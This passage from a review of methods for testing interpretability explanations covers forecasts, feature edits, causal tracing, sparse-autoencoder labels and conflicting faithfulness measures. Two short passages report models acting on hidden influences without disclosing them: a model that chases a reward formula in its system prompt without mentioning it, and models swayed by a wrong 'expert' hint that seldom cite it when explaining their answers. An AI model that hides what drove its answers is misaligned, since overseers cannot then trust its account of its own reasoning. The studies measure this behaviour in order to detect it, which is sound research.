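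That score overstates how good the forecasts were. From the published figures, about 53 of the 79 models favored the correct rule, including 45 of the 59 with such a head. Predicting a model's rule from whether it has such a head would be right for about 72% of models, compared with 67% for predicting that every model favors the correct rule. Ablating the heads had almost no effect on either kind of sentence, so here the predictive heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule. Li and colleagues describe the suppression in the parentheses networks as a "proof of existence", not a general result.

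### When causal features predict best

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly after a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs in questions about whether a price falls within a range.

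The best method from Huang and colleagues starts with a known causal variable, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. It copies the activations that hold this variable from the new question into runs on familiar questions that the model answers correctly. If the model then gives the answers that the proposed algorithm implies, the method predicts that the model will answer the new question correctly. They call this "counterfactual simulation", but it involves intervening on the model, unlike the test with a separate predictor.

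The causal method was compared with a probe trained to detect correct answers from activations at the last word of the prompt. On ordinary price questions, the probe had the higher AUROC, at 0.955 compared with 0.907. With the new currency format, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, while the causal method's fell only to 0.856. The causal method did best on 8 of 10 such tests across five tasks.

Higher interchange accuracy generally went with better forecasts, but some activations in early layers had high interchange accuracy and still predicted correct answers poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using forecasts to choose between representations that have similar interchange accuracy.

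The two studies are compatible because they test different kinds of prediction. Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole network follows, and a side effect of learning the rule can be a good clue to that. Huang and colleagues predict whether one model's mechanism will keep working on a particular question, so it helps to check the mechanism itself.

A causal explanation can also suggest where a model will fail. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model performs a counting task. They inspected its attention patterns, identified a specific way to mislead it, and built a "visual illusion" that did so. One such success is limited evidence about the whole explanation, but it is unlikely to happen by luck, since most edits to a prompt would not have produced the predicted error.

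### Forecasting new interventions

Examiners can also ask what will happen when someone changes a component in a way the explainer has not tried. One study applied this test to two rival subcircuits of a very small network, numbered 34 and 44. Both matched the full network on ordinary, noisy and unusual inputs, so testing on inputs alone could not show which explained it better.

The researchers then changed individual components. If a component belonged to the subcircuit, they made the same change in the subcircuit and the full network and compared the effects. If it didn't, the subcircuit's forecast was that nothing would happen. They tried values within each component's usual range and values far outside it:

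| Component changed | Usual values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | 34 is slightly more accurate than 44 | Most subcircuits pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | Both pass | All subcircuits fail |

Subcircuit 34 had the better average, but only one of the four tests clearly favored it, and the researchers didn't consider the difference large enough to settle the question.

The effects of extreme changes inside the subcircuit were probably too easy to predict. The network uses tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Inputs of 1 and 2 give 0.76 and 0.96, while inputs of 10 and 20 both give almost exactly 1. Subcircuits with different weights therefore behave alike when a component has an extreme value, and a new intervention is useful only if rival explanations predict different results.

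Extreme changes outside the subcircuit, by contrast, broke every candidate. This shows that the excluded components can affect the output, but it doesn't help choose between the two subcircuits. It may not count against either one as an account of normal behavior, because the excluded components never normally take such values.

The subcircuits made these forecasts by calculation, without any labels, so the relabelling argument applies to this test.

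### Whether prediction is enough

Li and colleagues defend an *instrumentalist* view, which holds that science should predict what we observe and need not uncover the real causes. On this view, "this network checks nesting" is a good interpretation if it correctly predicts the network's answers, even if the heads that led researchers to it do none of the checking. They point out that geneticists usefully link red hair to painkiller tolerance through correlations alone. Editing genes can disrupt unrelated processes and give misleading results, even though it can seem more rigorous, and ablations may do the same in a neural network.

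The opposing view is that a clue to a model's behavior does not explain it. By Woodward's criterion, an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different, and a correlation between heads and rules doesn't show what would happen if the heads were changed. Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict what it will do. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example much like "French" and "recipe", in which a translation model is trained on texts where all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. If a neuron's label names the wrong one of these two properties, predictions based on it will fail when the model encounters a male teacher.

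Causal evidence has the same weakness if it comes only from familiar data. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found using chat conversations but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. They want interpretations to be predictive and to be refutable by interventions, so their position is closer to Li and colleagues' than the dispute suggests.

Li and colleagues could check their correlational forecasts because they had hundreds of networks and knew which rule each one followed. Someone studying a single large model has no comparable population, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that individual heads may matter less in such models.

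If understanding a network means being able to answer new questions about it, Li and colleagues' interpretation provides some understanding. A reader who knows what the heads track can make a good guess about how the network will classify "())(". But they would probably expect the network to follow the nesting rule less often after its sign-matching heads are flattened, when in fact it follows the rule more often on the new strings.

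## Making edits that the explanation says should work

In a forecasting test, an examiner chooses the intervention and a predictor says what will follow. In an edit test, someone with an explanation of the network is given a result to produce, such as making it answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", and must work out from the explanation what to change. The relabelling argument doesn't apply if they choose the edit by reading the labels, because they would change the wrong component if the labels were wrong.

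### The steps of an edit test

1. Write down the edit, the effect it should have, and what it should leave alone.
2. Apply the edit to the network.
3. Measure the target effect.
4. Measure the side effects on inputs that should not change.
5. Repeat the measurements with a control edit of the same size that is random or has nothing to do with the explanation.

In the three-part adder, a researcher who wants 27 + 58 to give 75 can lower the carry, B, from 1 to 0. This edit doesn't change the answer to 21 + 34. As a control, she can lower A by 1, which makes 27 + 58 give 84.

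She has to write down the prediction first because, after seeing the output, she can usually find some way to connect it with the label. Side effects matter because a crude edit can also produce the predicted answer. For example, a network that answers 75 to every sum would pass step 3.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give formulas for target and side effects when the edit replaces one fact with another. If p is the probability of the new answer before the edit and p* is its probability afterwards, then

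rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p).

A *paraphrase score* applies the same formula to reworded prompts. The *neighborhood score* uses prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same:

neighborhood score = 1 − |p* − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|).

Suppose an edit should make a model say that Paris is in Italy. For Paris, the edit raises the probability of "Italy" from 0.02 to 0.90, which gives a rewrite score of 0.90. The edit works, but it also raises the probability of "Italy" for Marseille from 0.02 to 0.30, which gives a neighborhood score of 0.71.

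The control edit is necessary because a large enough push in any direction can change a network's output. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, build it into their steering score. A language model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly a text expresses the target concept, and the score is

100 × max(0, (T_steered − max(T_unmodified, T_random)) / 4),

where each T is an average rating and "random" means steering with a random vector of the same length. If the ratings are 2.6 with the chosen feature, 0.2 with no steering and 0.4 with the random vector, the score is 55.

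### From Texas to California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best-known edits of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital, or it might have memorized the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace what influenced the answer, and grouped features with related labels. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". Some shortcuts run alongside this path. Cross-layer transcoders can show circuits that a network doesn't use, so they tested the graph on Claude itself. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects.

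They began by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

For the swap, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones. The model now said "Sacramento", as it should if it looks up the capital of whatever state these features represent.

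This is strong evidence about this prompt because the prediction was specific. A random edit might spoil the answer "Austin", but it would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had chosen. Pure memorization also doesn't explain why the "Texas" features would matter. The swap alone doesn't show whether the "California" features feed a separate step that finds capitals or just promote the word "Sacramento". The experiment that suppressed "say a capital" suggests a separate step. A more direct test would be to add the same features to a question about a state's largest city and see whether the answer becomes "Los Angeles".

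The strength of the edit is informative too. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit.

The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output, because their method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which makes some of the effects before that layer match the graph automatically. They also chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and report that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The swap therefore supports one explanation, but is much weaker evidence of how often such explanations are right.

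### Edits made by rewriting a description

The descriptions written by a natural language autoencoder offer another way to design an edit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed some words in a description and had the reconstructor convert both versions into vectors. If Δ is the edited vector minus the original one, they changed the activation h to

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the edit.

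They tried this on a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. In the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

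The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A more precise test, replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, did not change Opus 4.6's behavior. But it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located rhyme planning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the added vector may simply carry the word "mouse" and make it more likely, whether or not the original activation held a plan. The completions don't rule this out, since neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". Making the edit at other positions would be a useful control. In Haiku 3.5, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" at each word position in turn, and only the edit at the line break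 had an effect. A vector that merely promoted a word should also have worked at other positions.

A second edit does not name the answer. The system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions at one token of the formula so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and added the resulting vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

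Word promotion is a poor explanation of this result, since the edit replaces "reward" with "penalty" and the answer changes from even to odd. But the model always gives an odd number when the formula is absent, so an edit that only erased the reward would have the same effect as one that turned it into a penalty. A random vector is a weak control for this because it may leave the reward intact. A better test would have the user ask for an even number. The model would comply if the edit had only erased the reward, but might not if the edit had introduced a penalty for even numbers. The behavior also changes with small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

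### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Researchers long assumed that finding where a network stores information would show them where to edit it. In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights.

They located facts with *causal tracing*. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations a few layers at a time, and the layers where this raises the probability most supposedly store the fact. ROME is an editing method that changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer. Earlier researchers had justified it partly by causal tracing.

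For 652 facts, Hase and colleagues compared the tracing result at a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason may be that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Even so, the finding held for other editing methods, measures and models. Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the task that were closer to causal tracing. In the closest one, tracing results were related to editing success, but editing a fixed early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

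These results don't show that causal tracing is wrong about where information flows. A later layer can overwrite an answer that an earlier layer supplied, so an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replied that some ways of locating facts are more useful than others. Many methods find components that put a fact into the form the answer requires. Edits to these components can fail when the question's format changes, because the model can still retrieve the fact another way. Edits to the components that look up the fact were more robust to new formats and to attempts to retrain the model on the old fact. Locating a fact may therefore do little to predict whether an edit works on the original prompt, but it may help predict whether the edit will last.

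Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a more serious problem with the usual control. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where it represents truthfulness, and steering those heads made its answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment with 16 random heads, steering worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect, so the explanation passed by the usual standard.

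They then trained the edits instead of calculating them from average activations. The best edits at the chosen heads were about as effective as retraining the model's attention layers to be truthful, but so were many of the best edits at random heads. They also tried editing 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and 5 were enough on their own, though none of the 5 stood out in the probe results.

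The original control compared a good edit at the chosen heads with poor edits elsewhere. Researchers who train an edit should therefore put the same effort into training the control.

### Labels that fit the input but not the output

Researchers usually label sparse autoencoder features by the text that activates them, but these labels may not reveal what the features do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seem to represent "green". They are active on similar text and promote similar words. When asked for the color of grass, the model answers "Green". Suppressing one of the features changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect.

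The first feature connects to later features for hexadecimal color codes, while the second connects to features for naming colors. Based on this difference, the researchers also tried suppressing the first feature when asking for the hex value of green. The answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A label such as "green in color codes" would have predicted both results.

They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which would change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group and was scored on a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and 0.5 means chance. Given only the text that activates each feature, it scored 0.457. Adding the words each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355, still far from reliable.

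Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the *output score*, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and calculate

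output score = (1 − r/V) × p after the edit, minus the same quantity before it.

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

A feature in Gemma 2 that is active on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no clear effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". A "hair" feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it turned a sentence about seeing a woman in the distance into one about a girl whose hair was a mess. Most features had at most one high score. Those with high input scores were mainly in early layers, and those with high output scores were mainly in late ones.

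Dropping features with low output scores improved steering, while dropping the same number at random did not. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, over the scores published by its creators. Compared with their own run without filtering, the average score rose by a factor of about 1.9 in one layer (from 0.293 to 0.546) and about 1.2 in another (from 0.387 to 0.470). Prompting the model to include the concept scored about 1.07.

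AI agents that choose features face the same problem. Tan and colleagues asked ten agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts. The best agent's features scored 92.9 on distinguishing texts about the concept from similar texts, close to the 98.9 scored by features that experts had chosen. The best agent's features scored only 31.5 on steering, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features.

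In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found other reasons why steering is unreliable. They first reproduced the kind of result Anthropic had reported. In Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Steering generally worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and often did little in late ones. The steering strength that worked also varied by feature.

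Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. A third feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also responded to exposure in photography, and suppressing it removed that meaning too. Both edits did what the features' activations suggested, so the errors were in the labels. A researcher who had tested the edits only on texts about coffee or chemical hazards would have missed them.

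Ronge and colleagues present these as examples and do not estimate how common such failures are.

### Edits that push the network into unnatural states

Even a well-chosen edit can succeed for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily an edit can produce activations that no real input would. Suppose a network's activations for one kind of input all lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the center.

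The study found such shifts with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. It also notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

An edit that pushes an activation outside its normal range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But the unusual activation can switch on a normally inactive pathway, like the dormant neuron that changed a verb in an earlier example. The test can then confirm a false explanation. The pathway might also change behavior only in situations that the researcher didn't test.

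Someone who only wants a model to talk about coffee may not care which pathway the edit works through. But to show that the model normally uses a feature to talk about coffee, researchers should check how far the edited activations are from natural ones and whether a weaker edit has a proportionally smaller effect. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths is poor evidence about how the model normally behaves.

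A label can still be wrong when the activations are natural. For example, the subspace that corrected wrong arithmetic answers held the model's prediction rather than the correct answer.

### True explanations that fail because other components compensate

An edit can also fail when the explanation is right about the component. Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer. A researcher removes the head and expects the logit to fall by 2.0. But later components contribute 1.5 more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.5, which makes the head look much less important than it is.

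*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this kind of compensation in language models recalling facts, where disabling one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual attention heads in a Pythia model with a billion weights, using a million tokens of ordinary text. Other components partly made up for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but removing one of these heads usually still caused a small but noticeable change. The same pattern appeared across model families and sizes.

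These findings suggest that networks have backup components waiting to take over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components are active all along and normally push against the signal. Removing the signal removes their reason to push. They call such a component a *counterweight* and describe its contribution to the answer as

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The *dose* λ is the strength of the signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. "Own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2 normally and +1 when the signal is removed. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to compensate for the missing signal.

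Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. They varied the signal in these neurons and measured 81 later components. Of these, 68 responded reliably, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. Lines fitted to the components' contributions at signal strengths of 1, 0 and −1 predicted their contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A component that switched on only after the signal had disappeared would not follow such a line.

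The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the components were chosen for having weights that link them to words for true and false. The line also holds only within the signal's normal range. But the same pattern appeared in the two-name circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads that could be tested were counterweights.

If this account is right, compensation is predictable, and a more complete explanation would include it. The researcher who expected the logit to fall by 2.0 could measure the compensation with mild edits and correct her prediction. She could also remove the head while holding all later components at their original activations. If the logit then falls by 2.0, her explanation was right about the head's direct contribution but left out the components that respond to it.

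## Where the tests disagree, and how to combine them

The following example is invented. A language model translates Spanish and French into English. The word "sol" means "sun" in Spanish and "ground" in French, so the model has to work out which language it is reading. A researcher finds a circuit that does this. One of its components is a feature that she labels "Spanish text", and she runs seven tests:

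| Test | Invented result | Fact about the network behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate everything outside the circuit | Faithfulness 0.96 | The circuit is enough to choose between "sun" and "ground" |
| Swap the feature between Spanish and French sentences | Interchange accuracy 94% | Later components use the feature to choose the translation |
| Predict activations from the label | Simulation score 0.67 | The feature is equally active on Portuguese |
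| Rebuild activations from a description | Fraction of variance explained 0.71 with the label, 0.70 without | The feature accounts for about 1% of the variance |
| Count bits | 186 for this label, 208 for a correct one | The feature is active on Portuguese, but Portuguese is rare in the data |
| Forecast new translations | 96% correct with the label, 95% without | The model translates well, so anyone who knows both languages can forecast it |
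| Amplify the feature to make the model write Spanish | 3% of outputs in Spanish, the same as with a random vector | The feature affects how the model reads, not which language it writes |

The first two scores are high although the label is too narrow, because neither depends on the label's wording, as the relabelling argument shows, and every test sentence was Spanish or French. The simulation score does detect the problem. If a tenth of the texts are Spanish, a tenth are Portuguese and the feature is equally active on both, the label's predictions correlate at 0.67 with the real activations.

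In a collection of 1,000 web pages, 8 of them Portuguese, counting bits favors the wrong label. "Spanish text" takes 96 bits at 8 bits per character, plus 10 for the number of mistakes and 80 to identify them, for a total of 186. "Spanish or Portuguese text" has no mistakes but takes 208 bits. If 100 pages were Portuguese, the shorter label would take 1,106 bits, and counting bits would favor the longer one.

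The low forecasting gain doesn't count against the label, because the predictor had little left to learn. The failed edit shows that "Spanish text" is ambiguous, since it could describe what activates the feature or what the feature makes the model write. *From Input to Output* (2026) handles this by scoring three statements about each feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected.

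### What each test can miss

In this table, "graph" means the components, the connections and the values they take.

| Test | What it reads | How a wrong explanation can pass | Control that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit ablation | Graph | Pruning builds a circuit the network doesn't use | Search for a circuit for a nonsense task; test on new kinds of input |
| Interchange | Graph | A powerful alignment map does the algorithm's work | Fit the same map to an untrained network |
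| Causal scrubbing | Graph, and the rules behind the labels | Two properties always occur together in the data | Inputs that separate the two properties |
| Activation prediction | Label | The sample leaves out the label's mistakes | Shuffled labels and near-miss examples |
| Rebuilding from text | Label | The reconstructor learns to decode false text | A reconstructor trained separately; fact-checking |
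| Description length | Either | The explanation captures a pattern in the data, not in the network | Interventions |
| Forecasting | Label, and anything else in the explanation | The predictor already knows the answer | Forecasts without the explanation |
| Editing | Both | A large push activates an unusual pathway | Equally strong control edits; natural values |

### Measured disagreements

In the invented example, one feature has a fairly good label but is useless for making a model write Spanish. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how common such mismatches are. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and gave each two scores. One measured how well a language model could use the features' labels to pick out texts that activate them, and the other measured how well the features worked for steering.

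The rankings of autoencoders by label quality and by usefulness for steering had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. For two autoencoders picked at random, the one with better labels is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders and close to zero among the densest. It also disappeared when Wang, Hu and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's next-word probabilities.

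Measures of similarity can also be poor guides to causal importance. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. They measured the overlap between the sparse autoencoder features active when a model answered directly and those active when it answered after reasoning. They then ablated the shared features and recorded how far the probability of the answer fell.

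Overlap helped find features that mattered, but it was a poor guide to how much the answer depended on them. Ablating the shared features lowered the answer's probability almost as much as ablating the same number of the most active features, while ablating random features did almost nothing. However, only 54% of cases with above-median overlap also had an above-median causal effect, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

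*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audited individual features and found a stronger relationship. How closely a learned feature matched its target's direction had a correlation of 0.657 with how specifically ablating the feature affected the target. There were serious exceptions, though. One feature in a deliberately degraded autoencoder had a similarity of 0.92 to its target, high enough to count as a match, but was never active when the target was present. For image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared the standard scores for sparse autoencoders and found only three pairs with a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative.

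Steering can also overstate how much a network relies on a feature. Researchers had found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on names the model knows little about. Strongly amplifying it makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced this result and then tried a gentler test. They took the feature's natural value from a question about an unfamiliar name and copied it into a matched question about a familiar one. They define

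sufficiency = (change caused by copying the value) / (natural difference between the two questions).

Suppose the model declines 80% of questions about unfamiliar names and 10% of those about familiar ones. If copying the feature's value from the unfamiliar case into the familiar one raises the 10% to 17%, the copy has transferred 7 points of a 70-point difference, so sufficiency is 0.1. The real feature also transferred only a small fraction of the difference. It can control the behavior when pushed hard, but there is little evidence that its normal values produce it.

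Che and Li also measured how much of the behavior disappears when they replace the feature's value with the one from the familiar question. For a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates familiar from unfamiliar names, copying the value in had a strong effect, but removing it had a weak one. This could happen if other components carry the same information. In Gemma, a similar direction showed the opposite pattern.

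Two causal scores can disagree even when both use ablation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size that automatic methods had found in language models. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then tested the circuits on new prompts, mostly by checking how often each gave the same answer as the full model. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

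The type of ablation strongly affected how often the faithfulness score picked the worse of two circuits that Geng and colleagues had modified. On a task about comparing years, the score did so in 4.4% of pairs with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. The comparison somewhat favors resample ablation, because the test on new prompts always used resampling. Still, restoring some of the model's normal signals reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases, so the artificial conditions that ablation creates seem to cause part of the problem.

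A disagreement alone doesn't show which score is right. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 measures on ten systems with known explanations, including the MOS 6502 chip. The researchers also planted six errors that are invisible in normal operation or appear only under particular interventions. Scores based on matching outputs, compression or correlations did not detect them consistently. Interchange accuracy detected two, and only the researchers' own measure, which also disturbs components that the explanation leaves out, detected all six. They designed both the errors and this measure, so an independent set of errors would be a fairer test.

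### One formula for eight measures

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that many disagreements are not measurement errors. In their view, "faithfulness" is an incomplete requirement, and each measure completes it differently. They rewrite eight published measures in one form:

Faith(e) = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν.

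Here e is the explanation, and the other symbols stand for three choices:

- ν determines the comparisons, such as which parts of the input to remove.
- ℓ determines what counts as a good result for the explanation in each comparison.
- A combines the results into one number, usually by averaging.

The eight measures apply to explanations of a single output. These explanations either rate the importance of each part of the input or pick out the parts that matter. Some measures test whether the ratings predict changes in the output. Others test whether removing the important parts lowers the model's score for its answer, or whether keeping only those parts preserves that score.

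Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four input parts and a score of 20. Removing one part at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations rate the parts differently:

| Ratings | Prediction error (lower is better) | Score lost when keeping only the top two (lower is better) | Score lost when removing the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
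| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation wins once. The first predicts every single removal perfectly, but its top two parts are worth only 1 point without the others.

Two measures can each be described exactly and still be imperfect estimates of the same quantity. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column and an electronic one measures resistance, but both estimate temperature. This makes one of the paper's arguments unconvincing, namely that the measures must define different quantities because the formula reproduces each one exactly.

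A list of important parts doesn't specify whether the output needs those parts or whether they are enough to produce it. For example, a circuit with only one of two redundant attention heads can have good faithfulness and poor completeness. To score a circuit properly, researchers must first decide whether they are claiming that its parts are necessary or that they are sufficient.

The purpose of an explanation can help settle the choice. US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo splits the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. This divides responsibility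 sensibly but is poor advice for the applicant, because correcting either the credit history or the card use would remove all 4 points.

The formula covers only tests that change the input and leave the model unchanged. Its three choices have clear counterparts in circuit research, including the kind of ablation and whether to average before calculating percentages. However, the formula evaluates explanations using only the model's outputs, so it can't test whether they match the model's intermediate steps. The argument also doesn't justify every high score. If an alignment map finds an algorithm in an untrained network, the result doesn't reflect a different but reasonable meaning of "faithful", because the network can't do the task.

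### Evidence about a particular variable

Even after a researcher has stated a precise claim, a favorable result may have nothing to do with the variable she names. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes that researchers match each result with a control that is as similar as possible but contains no information about that variable. Only the excess counts:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the control.

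The researcher must also report any remaining differences between the two, such as the size of the edits.

Eftekharizadeh applied this standard to models' explanations of their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a remark that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In the three main models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their choice, the models mentioned the expert at most 6.4% of the time. They might still have used the remark internally while writing the explanation, so Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of evidence:

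- *A few important components.* Some components seemed to carry much of the remark's effect on the explanation. But they had only 1.85 times the effect of similar random components, short of the required factor of 2.
- *Copied activations.* Copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage moved the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved them by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on what the expert had said.
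- *A readable direction.* In Llama 3.2 3B, a set of directions captured about 95% of the variation linked to the expert's choice. Removing the relevant direction had more effect than removing a random direction with similar geometry. But directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, and the standard allowed less than 50%.

None of the three main models met the standard. A fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, met it in one test, which replaced the activation along the direction with its value for a different expert choice. The effect was about 0.05% of the effect of changing the remark itself, and the edits were roughly 3 to 12 times larger than the control edits. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the test could not separate the two.

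Two findings survived the tests. The remark changes the models' answers, and the models' activations contain the expert's choice. It is still unknown whether the explanations use that information, because Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test as "not established" rather than as evidence of absence. The 50% limit is a convention, and the 24% to 39% of the effect that scrambled labels did not reproduce might be real. The scrambled labels were still useful, because the result would have looked convincing with only the random direction as a control.

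### A combined procedure

Averaging the tests would hide conflicts like those in the translation example. Van der Ben and colleagues note that researchers can't reduce even the main benchmark for sparse autoencoders to one score. It seems better to run the tests in sequence and use each one to reject or narrow the explanation. The five steps below are a proposal, and none of the studies above ran all of them on one explanation.

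*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends evaluating explanations on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. The five steps don't measure stability, so a researcher should repeat them with different random seeds and samples, which increases the work proportionally.

**1. Causal check.** The researcher starts here because there is little point in labelling a component that the network doesn't use. She swaps in values that occur naturally and disturbs the components that her explanation leaves out. In the tests by Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 30 interventions were usually enough to expose a wrong explanation, but if an explanation fails on only 1 intervention in 100, she needs about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The check can't distinguish between two algorithms that both pass, and a contrived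 alignment map can still pass.

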